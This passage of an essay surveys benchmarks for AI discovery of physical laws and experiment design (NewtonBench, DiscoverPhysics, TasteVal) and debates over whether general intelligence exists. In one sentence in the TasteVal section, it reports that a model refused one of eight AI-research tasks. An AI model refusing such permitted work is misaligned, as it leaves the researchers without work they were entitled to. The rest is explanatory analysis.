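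Even this network learned Kepler's description instead of Newton's. Which description it learned depended on how many past positions it received as input. The table shows how well linear probes could recover the force and the ellipse from inside the network, where 1 is a perfect score.

| Positions visible to the network | Force | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
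| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

A short calculation shows why two positions favour Newton. If Δ is the time between observations and a is the planet's acceleration, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + aΔ².

Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around the sun, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and the time step Δ is 0.2. It is now at (1, 0), and one step ago it was at (0.980, −0.199). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration points towards the sun and subtracts Δ² = 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives the correct next position, (0.980, 0.199). A network given only two positions has to work out something equivalent to the acceleration, whereas a network given a hundred can fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

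The network with the longer memory also predicted better, because fitting many points reduces the effect of noise. Anyone choosing between the two by prediction error would therefore have discarded the Newtonian one.

Limiting the network's memory to two positions builds in part of Newton's theory, that a planet's next position depends only on where it is and how it is moving. Liu and colleagues consider this assumption very general, and it is much weaker than what some earlier systems needed. In 2023, for example, Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in. But two positions are enough only because every sun in Liu and colleagues' data has the same pull. In Vafa and colleagues' data the suns' masses vary tenfold, so a network would need at least three positions to infer how strongly a particular sun pulls.

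The two teams also tested for different things. Liu and colleagues used a probe, which can show that a network contains information about force but not that the network uses this information in a new task. Vafa and colleagues measured that use. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's description would perform better in unfamiliar situations. They also point out that a probe can detect only what researchers already know to look for, and that their network does not produce an equation.

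### Altered laws and limited experiments

These networks could learn only from the data they were given, whereas AI agents built on language models can run experiments, as Angluin's learner could. It is hard to test whether these agents can discover a law, because language models are trained on physics textbooks, and an agent that produces F = Gm₁m₂/r² may only be recalling it. Researchers therefore put agents in simulated worlds with laws that differ from ours.

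*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) creates 108 new laws by changing the exponents, constants or mathematical operations in 12 familiar ones, including gravitation and the refraction of light. In the simplest setting, an agent chooses two masses and a distance, and the program returns the force. If doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter, the force falls with the cube of the distance. In harder settings, the agent may see only the resulting motion and have to work back to the force using other equations it is given. Each law has three settings, making 324 tasks.

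The number of experiments is limited, and *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes that agents know from the start which variables matter. The main score, symbolic accuracy, counts a law as correct if it has the right form, even if its constants are wrong. Predictive accuracy is scored separately, and an agent that finds the right form can still predict badly if it gets a constant wrong.

NewtonBench mostly tests whether an agent can correct a remembered law by experiment. Its easy laws differ from the textbook versions by only one or two changes, so recalling the original is still a good start. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) instead controls how much prior knowledge the agent receives.

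In *Gravity-Bench-v1* (Koblischke, Jang and colleagues, 2025), an agent studies pairs of orbiting bodies, some of which obey altered physics, and must plan how to use a limited number of observations. According to *MaD Physics* (2026), which adds a trade-off between the quality of each measurement and the resources it uses, the agent's answer in Gravity-Bench is either a number or true or false. A correct answer therefore shows that the agent collected and analysed its data well, but the agent might still be unable to state the law.

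*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can explain motion as well as predict it. Its 22 simulated worlds have features such as invisible particles, forces that change over time and gravity with a fractional exponent. After several rounds of experiments, the agent submits a program that predicts the motion and an explanation in words. It needs both to pass (*EvoSCM*, 2026). In May 2026 the strongest of eleven models passed half the worlds and consistently failed those where it had to uncover something hidden.

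The newest scores come from *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, which Yu, Feng and colleagues published in late November 2026. They tested three smaller models, rather than the strongest available, with a program called EpiCompass, which makes a model record its hypotheses, its confidence in each, and the results for and against each.

| Model with EpiCompass | NewtonBench, all tasks | NewtonBench, hardest tasks | DiscoverPhysics, one attempt | DiscoverPhysics, at least one success in three |
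|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 72.1% | 16.7% | 3.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 11.1% | 3.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 53.0% | 17.6% | 15.2% | 36.4% |

On the easiest NewtonBench tasks, all three models scored above 90 per cent. Without EpiCompass, their overall scores were 66.5, 46.6 and 37.7 per cent. Since the models and the limits on experiments stayed the same, the improvement came from better handling of hypotheses and evidence. Yu and colleagues examined 243 NewtonBench runs by Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Without the record, the model made claims that its data didn't support in 25.1 per cent of runs, and in 15.7 per cent it kept a hypothesis after identifying evidence that conflicted with it. With the record, these figures fell to 19.8 and 9.5 per cent.

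Better prediction didn't always bring better explanations. On DiscoverPhysics, EpiCompass reduced Gemini-3.7-Flash's prediction error tenfold, but its explanation score fell slightly, from 0.539 to 0.506. *EurekaBench* (2026) found a similar gap in tests based on real scientific problems. The best agents predicted about as accurately as human scientists but did much worse at drawing scientific insights from their models.

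An agent may fail to find a law because the data don't contain enough information to identify it. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) keeps the law the same and changes only how the agent observes the system. In one version the data provably can't identify the law, and in the other they can. In the first version, the agent should say that the question is open, as should someone who can only watch a single pendulum clock behind glass.

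Recall is no help when nobody knows the right answer. *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* gave an agent data on how the performance of AI models changes with quantities such as their size. The agent's formulas predicted results outside the range of the data more accurately than the ones human researchers had devised. This is good evidence that an agent can find new and useful regularities. But a formula that extrapolates well may still, like Kepler's laws, only summarize patterns that a deeper law explains.

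### Choosing experiments well

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently an AI system experiments when computing time is limited. Its eight tasks, such as choosing training data or training a small language model, come from AI research. The system under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets at most 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, and 120 hours in total.

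Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. If an expert needs all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The estimate covers seven tasks because the model refused another. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours to match 40 hours of an expert's experiments. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final solutions has doubled about every 15 months.

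The 40 hours don't include the model's own thinking, so a model can think more and experiment less. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep thinking while its experiments ran, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, though the confidence interval was wide enough to include no improvement. A model can also skip an experiment if it can predict the result. In a separate test on 1,173 experiments, the best models' predictions were about halfway in accuracy between repeating the previous score and the limit set by random variation.

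TasteVal judges experiments by their results, whereas Anthropic's similarly named TASTE measures whether a model agrees with AI safety researchers about which of two research proposals is better. The researchers agree with each other only about 77 per cent of the time. A solution can score well on TasteVal without anyone understanding why it works. Jaffe and Sherburn found no entirely new idea among 540 solutions that the models submitted. They found none in the experts' solutions either, so this doesn't show that people are more inventive, and tasks this short may not require invention.

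The tasks also provide a quick, reliable score after each experiment, which scientists often don't have. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. Experts were still better at judging results. The best of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

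## Whether a bounded reasoner can be generally intelligent

In December 2025, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, had called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

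LeCun thinks people seem general only to themselves. He reasons that they are "general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but that there are many others they can't imagine (quoted in Sullivan, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*). His example of a human weakness was chess, where a cheap computer beats people because they don't have enough memory to search through many possible lines of play.

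Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. But he argues that a general architecture can, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He considers human brains and large AI models to be approximate Turing machines in this sense. He also finds it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

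Taken literally, Hassabis's claim about learning is too strong. A Turing machine can carry out any computation once someone supplies the program, but a learner has to find the program. Gold proved that no machine can find one for every computable function, even with unlimited time. The claim does hold in the limit for functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, which is still an enormous range. But "enough time" may be longer than the age of the universe, so we can infer little from the claim about what a bounded reasoner can learn.

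### Counting functions

In a follow-up post, LeCun said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He granted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper could carry out any computation, but objected that people would be hopelessly slow at almost all computations.

He also compared the number of possible visual tasks with the number a brain can represent. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, a visual task with a yes-or-no answer is a function from a million bits to one bit. There are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions, and describing a typical one takes about 10^301,030 bits. The brain has roughly 10^14 connections between neurons. Describing them all at 32 bits each takes 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so brains can represent only a vanishingly small share of the possible functions.

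The count is correct, but it rules out universal intelligence for every physical system, not just for people. Almost all of these functions have no description much shorter than a complete table of their values, and nothing in the observable universe could store such a table. Hassabis doesn't dispute that universal intelligence is physically impossible.

Ciphers are better evidence for LeCun's view. No person or known algorithm can feasibly learn a good cipher's secret key from its output, and every phone uses such ciphers. Cryptographers design them to be unlearnable, so our inability to learn them doesn't come from a failure to imagine them.

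Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, reply directly to Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They deny that they have confused two kinds of intelligence and say that people have neither. They also take the chess example further. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human player in history, only looks good at chess compared with other people, since it is no longer difficult to write a program that beats him.

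This confuses being good at a task with being able to learn new ones. Carlsen plays chess worse than a computer, but he learned the game, and could have learned bridge or accounting instead. A chess program can do none of this. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention echolocation, which some animals do far better than people. Some blind people do learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. They are much worse at it than bats, but they have learned a skill that few of their ancestors needed.

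### No free lunch

LeCun also makes a theoretical argument in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation. He says the no-free-lunch theorems make completely general intelligence impossible. David Wolpert proved one of these theorems for learning in 1996 and another, with William Macready, for search methods in 1997.

The elementary cellular automata make the learning theorem easy to see. A rule gives a new value, 0 or 1, for each of eight neighbourhoods. Suppose a learner has seen five of them and must predict the other three. There are 2³ = 8 ways to complete the table, all consistent with what the learner has seen. Whatever the learner predicts, the results are as follows:

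| Unseen entries predicted correctly | Number of completions |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 |

The average is (3 + 6 + 3 + 0)/8 = 1.5 correct out of three, the same as guessing by coin toss. This holds for any five observations, so every learner averages 1.5 over all 256 rules. A learner that follows the patterns it finds does no better on average than one that predicts the opposite.

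Successes become rare as the number of unseen cases grows. With 100 unseen cases, a learner gets at least 75 right under only about one in 3.5 million of the possible completions. This is close to LeCun's version of the theorem, that any system can learn only a small fraction of tasks efficiently.

The theorem gives every completion equal weight, however, and the world may not. Consider all possible laws for a ring of 64 cells, each holding 0 or 1. The ring has 2⁶⁴ states, and a law may send each of them to any state, so there are

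(2⁶⁴)^(2⁶⁴)

possible laws. Writing down a typical one takes 2⁷⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²¹, bits. After watching one step, an observer knows what happens to one of the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states and, if all these laws are equally likely, has learned nothing about the others.

If every cell follows the same rule and responds only to itself and its two neighbours, only 256 laws remain, and eight bits are enough to specify one. The first step now shows 64 neighbourhoods, which reveal the entire law about 99 per cent of the time if the starting row is random. The observer can then predict what follows any state it has never seen.

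The no-free-lunch theorem is consistent with a learner that assumes local rules being almost perfect in the small set of worlds where that assumption holds, even though the learner would do no better than chance on average over all possible laws. A learner's success therefore depends on how well its assumptions fit its world. The known laws of physics are local, so assuming locality works very well in our universe.

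Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a learner with finite energy that spreads its effort over infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each, so specialists should outperform it. They treat this as a restatement of the theorem, but it is a different argument. It assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with the others. But someone who learns Newton's law of gravitation can apply it to infinitely many orbits without learning each one separately. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, and warn that it can harm performance when the tasks compete for the same capacity.

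Their main practical example is AlphaFold, which achieved its results by specialising in proteins. They doubt that one AI system could predict protein structures and fold laundry as well as two specialists could, unless it contained specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. Some large language models work this way internally. But a system that can choose or train the right specialist for a new problem is general by any definition based on what the whole system can do.

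### Four definitions and a universal explainer

The dispute depends partly on what "intelligence" means. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition in 2007. They score an agent by its results in every computable environment:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ).

Here μ is an environment, V(μ) is the agent's expected total reward in it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. Because the weights are unequal, the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply, and some agents score higher than others. Hutter's AIXI has the highest possible score.

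Goldfeder and colleagues call this definition infeasible because no finite agent can do well in every computable environment. That rules out a perfect score, but the measure still gives every agent a score. A finite agent could even score arbitrarily close to the maximum, because the weights have a finite sum and a finite number of environments therefore carry almost all of it. Such an agent might be far too large to build. Legg's theorem on predictors likewise implies that a predictor needs a longer program to guarantee mastery of more complex sequences. A more practical problem is that no procedure can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can compute an agent's exact score. The score also does not account for how much computing the agent uses.

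François Chollet's 2019 definition is closer to the position of a bounded reasoner. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Roughly, for each task in some chosen range, the score is

difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over the tasks. A skill therefore counts for less if the designers built it in or if the system needed a huge amount of practice. For example, AlphaZero played about 44 million practice games of chess, far more than any grandmaster plays in a lifetime, so its results overstate its intelligence by this measure.

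Companies tend to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by results. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The table lists Goldfeder and colleagues' objections to four definitions of AGI.

| Source | What the system must do | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | achieve goals in all computable environments, weighted by simplicity | not possible with finite resources |
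| Chollet | acquire new skills efficiently | calls human intelligence "general" while admitting that it is limited |
| Hassabis | do almost any cognitive task that people can do | leaves out physical tasks and everything people can't do |
| OpenAI | outperform people at most economically valuable work | testing it would take an ever-growing list of tasks |

They propose a replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which is the ability to learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how fast a system learns. As they acknowledge, this is close to Chollet's definition, but they reject the word "general" and don't want to use human performance as the benchmark. They haven't defined which tasks count as useful, so their definition is also hard to test in full.

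Much of the disagreement is about the term "general intelligence". LeCun told Manyika that he has no doubt machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. Anyone who uses the term to mean a broad but limited ability can accept LeCun's count and the no-free-lunch theorem without giving it up.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. His argument starts from the premise that a universal computer can perform every kind of computation. If an alien could understand things that people never could, he reasons, the difference would therefore have to lie in its speed or memory, and people can make up for their limits in both with machines and writing.

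Deutsch's claim is about understanding, so chess computers and unpredictable weather are not counterexamples. A person can understand why a chaotic system is unpredictable or how a cipher works without being able to predict the system or break the cipher. But the argument doesn't show that people would find every explanation. An explanation that takes a minute to follow may take longer than the age of the universe to discover, just as a 128-bit key is easy to check but infeasible to guess. Some explanations may also be too long for anyone to grasp as a whole. With notes or other extra memory, a person could store such an explanation and check it line by line, but many people would not call that understanding it.

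### Hassabis's conjecture

In his Nobel Prize lecture of December 2024, Hassabis conjectured that a learning algorithm on an ordinary (classical) computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature.

Hassabis's evidence comes from systems like AlphaFold and DeepMind's Go programs, which find good answers among too many possibilities to check one by one. A typical protein could fold into about 10³⁰⁰ shapes, yet in the body it quickly folds into the right one. Hassabis thinks selection has given natural systems a structure that learning algorithms can exploit. Evolution shaped living things, and the mountains and planetary orbits we see are the ones stable enough to last. He doesn't expect the same of artificial problems such as factoring large numbers, which may have no pattern to learn.

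The conjecture does well on proteins and hurricanes, although AlphaFold needed a great deal of laboratory data. The harder cases depend on the words "pattern", "nature" and "model":

| System | What an efficient classical learner can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | learn the laws and long-run averages, and forecast days ahead | predict the weather on a particular day next year |
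| Quantum chains built to carry out computations | learn every interaction from suitable data | predict the later behaviour, if a standard type of conjecture about quantum computers holds |
| Encrypted devices | learn how one transistor behaves | predict the output without the key, if the cipher is secure |
| Black holes, if they behave pseudorandomly | predict simple averages | learn the full evolution from experiments |

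Weather is not a serious counterexample to Hassabis's conjecture, since he could reasonably say that the climate is the pattern and the details of the weather on a distant day are noise. But if "pattern" means whatever an efficient learner can extract from the data, the conjecture is true by definition. To be testable, it needs a definition of "pattern" that doesn't depend on what such a learner can extract.

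The quantum chains are a stronger challenge, because they separate discovering a pattern from modelling it. To defend the conjecture, one would have to argue that such chains don't occur in nature. Theorists designed them to perform computations, and nobody has shown that an ordinary magnet does anything similar. But quantum computers obey the same physics as magnets, so the conjecture can't follow from the laws of physics alone. It would also need a fact about which systems form without a designer.

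The same applies to encrypted devices, which are physical objects but were made by people to be unpredictable. Black holes would be a clearer counterexample because nobody made them, though Yang and Engelhardt's proof covers only a simplified model. Natural counterexamples would also be hard to find even if they were common, because scientists would probably record them as noise.

Selection provides some support for the conjecture, but it doesn't always favour systems that are easy to learn. Prey animals benefit from being hard to predict, and so do parasites that keep changing the molecules on their surface. Evolution could in principle produce something like a cipher, although no known organism has anything close to one that a computer couldn't break.

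### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

Some researchers think they can prove that AGI is infeasible. The most formal attempt is by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation and that an algorithm for human-like behaviour therefore exists, but they claim that nobody can find one from data in a feasible time.

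They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and access to every machine-learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. She receives pairs of a situation and something a person might do in it. From these she has to produce a program, no longer than some limit, that chooses suitable behaviour in new situations. The standard is very low. If ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are suitable in each situation, a random choice is right one per cent of the time. Her program only has to beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complex, and she only has to find such a program with reasonable probability.

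The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies random examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and promises that one of two things is true:

1. Some efficient program of limited length gets every answer right.
2. No program of that length does noticeably better than guessing.

The task is to determine which of the two cases holds. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable in general, by the usual standards of complexity theory.

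Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method. Someone could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, labelled as situations and human behaviour, and test the resulting program on new examples. The program would do better than chance if an accurate program existed, and no better than guessing if none did. Repeating this procedure a reasonable number of times would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. That contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method exists.

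Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They expect such systems to behave unlike people in exponentially many situations, even if they look convincing in casual tests. They argue that building separate models of language, reasoning and perception wouldn't help, because if engineers could combine them efficiently, they would have solved the original problem.

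Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. The data are examples of human behaviour at the start, but in the proof they can be examples of anything that a computer can generate efficiently. The theorem therefore shows that no method can learn every efficiently generated pattern, which computer scientists have known in some form since the 1980s. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the unlearnable patterns.

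Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would apply if we replaced "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard image collection that neural networks learned to label well in 2012. It would even apply to deciding whether a picture is brighter or darker than average, which is trivial to learn. Human behaviour is also highly structured. For example, nearly all the moves people make in chess are legal, so a learner can rule out most possibilities.

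The proof wrongly infers that a particular problem is hard from the fact that the whole family of problems is hard. Kearns and Valiant showed that, if certain encryption systems are secure, no efficient observer can learn every finite-state machine. Many particular machines are still easy to learn. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that it is as hard to learn as the worst cases.

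One possible repair to the argument relies on the fact that people can follow almost any algorithm. For example, someone could encrypt messages by hand, and nobody who saw only the results could learn to predict them. Guerzhoy replies that predicting a person's output without their secret key isn't an interesting test of human-like intelligence. If the data included the person's intermediate steps, the task might become much easier. It is also unclear whether people carry out arbitrary algorithms or mostly familiar ones that already exist as computer code.

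Any such proof must also account for the built-in assumptions of real learners. The networks that first did well on ImageNet search every part of a picture for the same small features, which suits photographs. Children learn human behaviour from limited experience, helped by brains shaped by evolution. A proof of impossibility would have to show that no set of assumptions makes human behaviour feasible to learn. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that a suitable set exists, and agrees that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

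*10 quick takes about AGI* argues that results in complexity theory mostly concern deterministic methods that solve every instance of a problem. This common objection applies only partly to the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. The proof also covers methods that use randomness and barely beat chance, but it still requires one method to work on every instance.

There is direct evidence against their reading of the theorem. They write that existing AI systems fail even the low standard they set for Dr Ingenia. But a language model's basic training task is to predict what people wrote next, and large models guess the exact word or word fragment about half the time, typically from tens of thousands of options. The theorem describes what happens as situations grow without limit, so no finite set of results can contradict it. For the same reason, we can't conclude from it that systems will fail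 on situations of the size people face.

Van Rooij and Guest have another concern, which doesn't depend on the theorem. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticizes AI research for a history of confusing its products with theories of the mind. The experiments on orbits give this some support. A network that predicted the motion of planets extremely well had not learned Newton's law, so a program that imitates people well may likewise reveal little about how they think. That limits what psychologists can learn from the program, but not what the program can do.

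### Complex systems and perfect models

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), reach the same pessimistic conclusion from the mathematics of complex systems. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, sets out their argument roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do.
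3. No mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough.
4. Therefore, AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith give several reasons for the third step. A complex system's behaviour depends on its long history, not just the last moment or two, and averages over time or space lose essential information about it. Small errors in a model of such a system grow exponentially. Even turbulence, one of the simplest complex systems, cannot be calculated exactly. They also argue that nobody could collect enough representative data on language, because each conversation depends on the speakers' intentions and circumstances at that moment.

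Rapaport replies that most of this concerns the mathematics people have now. To show that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to rule out every future kind of model, as Turing ruled out every possible procedure for solving the halting problem. They offer no such proof and rely partly on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport also notes that a textbook on complex systems they cite contradicts them, saying that such systems are algorithmic and that scientists can understand them.

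He rejects the second step too. An emulation copies in detail how a system works, while a simulation in Rapaport's sense only has to produce the same results, by any method. Most AI researchers want a machine whose abilities fall within the human range. They don't need to copy any particular person, and there is no generic brain to copy.

A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, shows why exponential errors matter less than Landgrebe and Smith suppose. Its motion is chaotic at large swings, so if someone builds the closest copy they can and releases both together, their motions will soon be completely different. But the copy is just as much a double pendulum as the original, and its swings have the same general character. Similarly, a machine could converse as well as a person without being able to predict what any actual person will say.

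Landgrebe and Smith might answer that the machine must still act in a world full of complex systems. Rapaport replies that people must too, and they manage with incomplete models. The safety of a self-driving car, for example, depends on whether it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers, and nobody requires a mathematical proof that it will have none. He quotes the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that a model must leave things out, because anyone who tried to account for everything would be unable to act.

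Although LeCun has doubts about the word "general", he gives a similar account of how limited minds succeed. He tells Manyika that describing their conversation with quantum field theory would require an impossibly large measurement and calculation. Scientists instead choose a representation that leaves out what they can't predict. Sometimes a better representation also makes a puzzling pattern simple. Seen from the Earth, some planets occasionally seem to move backwards, and ancient astronomers needed complicated rules to predict this. A model with the Sun at the centre explains the backward motion as the effect of one planet overtaking another.

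The argument about language has held up worst. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that nobody could gather the data to train a network that responds appropriately to any conversation as a whole. In July 2023, Rapaport observed that ChatGPT arguably already did this, though he distinguishes processing language from understanding it. Landgrebe and Smith also held that mastering language would be sufficient for AGI, so they can't easily dismiss fluent conversation as a narrow skill. They could still argue that these systems haven't mastered language.

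### How even are the abilities of current AI systems?

By May 2026 the two sides of the original dispute were no closer in their forecasts. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that Hassabis thought AGI possible within five years, while LeCun maintained that current AI systems aren't intelligent.

Current AI systems can clearly do many kinds of tasks. General-purpose language models hold conversations and write programs, and they choose AI experiments more efficiently than human experts do. One such model generated the proof behind Yang's method for learning the interactions in a quantum material. It is less clear how reliable these models are across such different tasks.

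In the conversation he published with Manyika, LeCun says a language model can seem remarkably clever and then get something basic wrong because its training didn't cover that version of the question.

Even occasional lapses matter in long tasks. If a system gets each step right 95 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get ten steps in a row right only about 60 per cent of the time, unless it corrects its mistakes. People make careless mistakes too, so the system's consistency should be compared with theirs on the same tasks.
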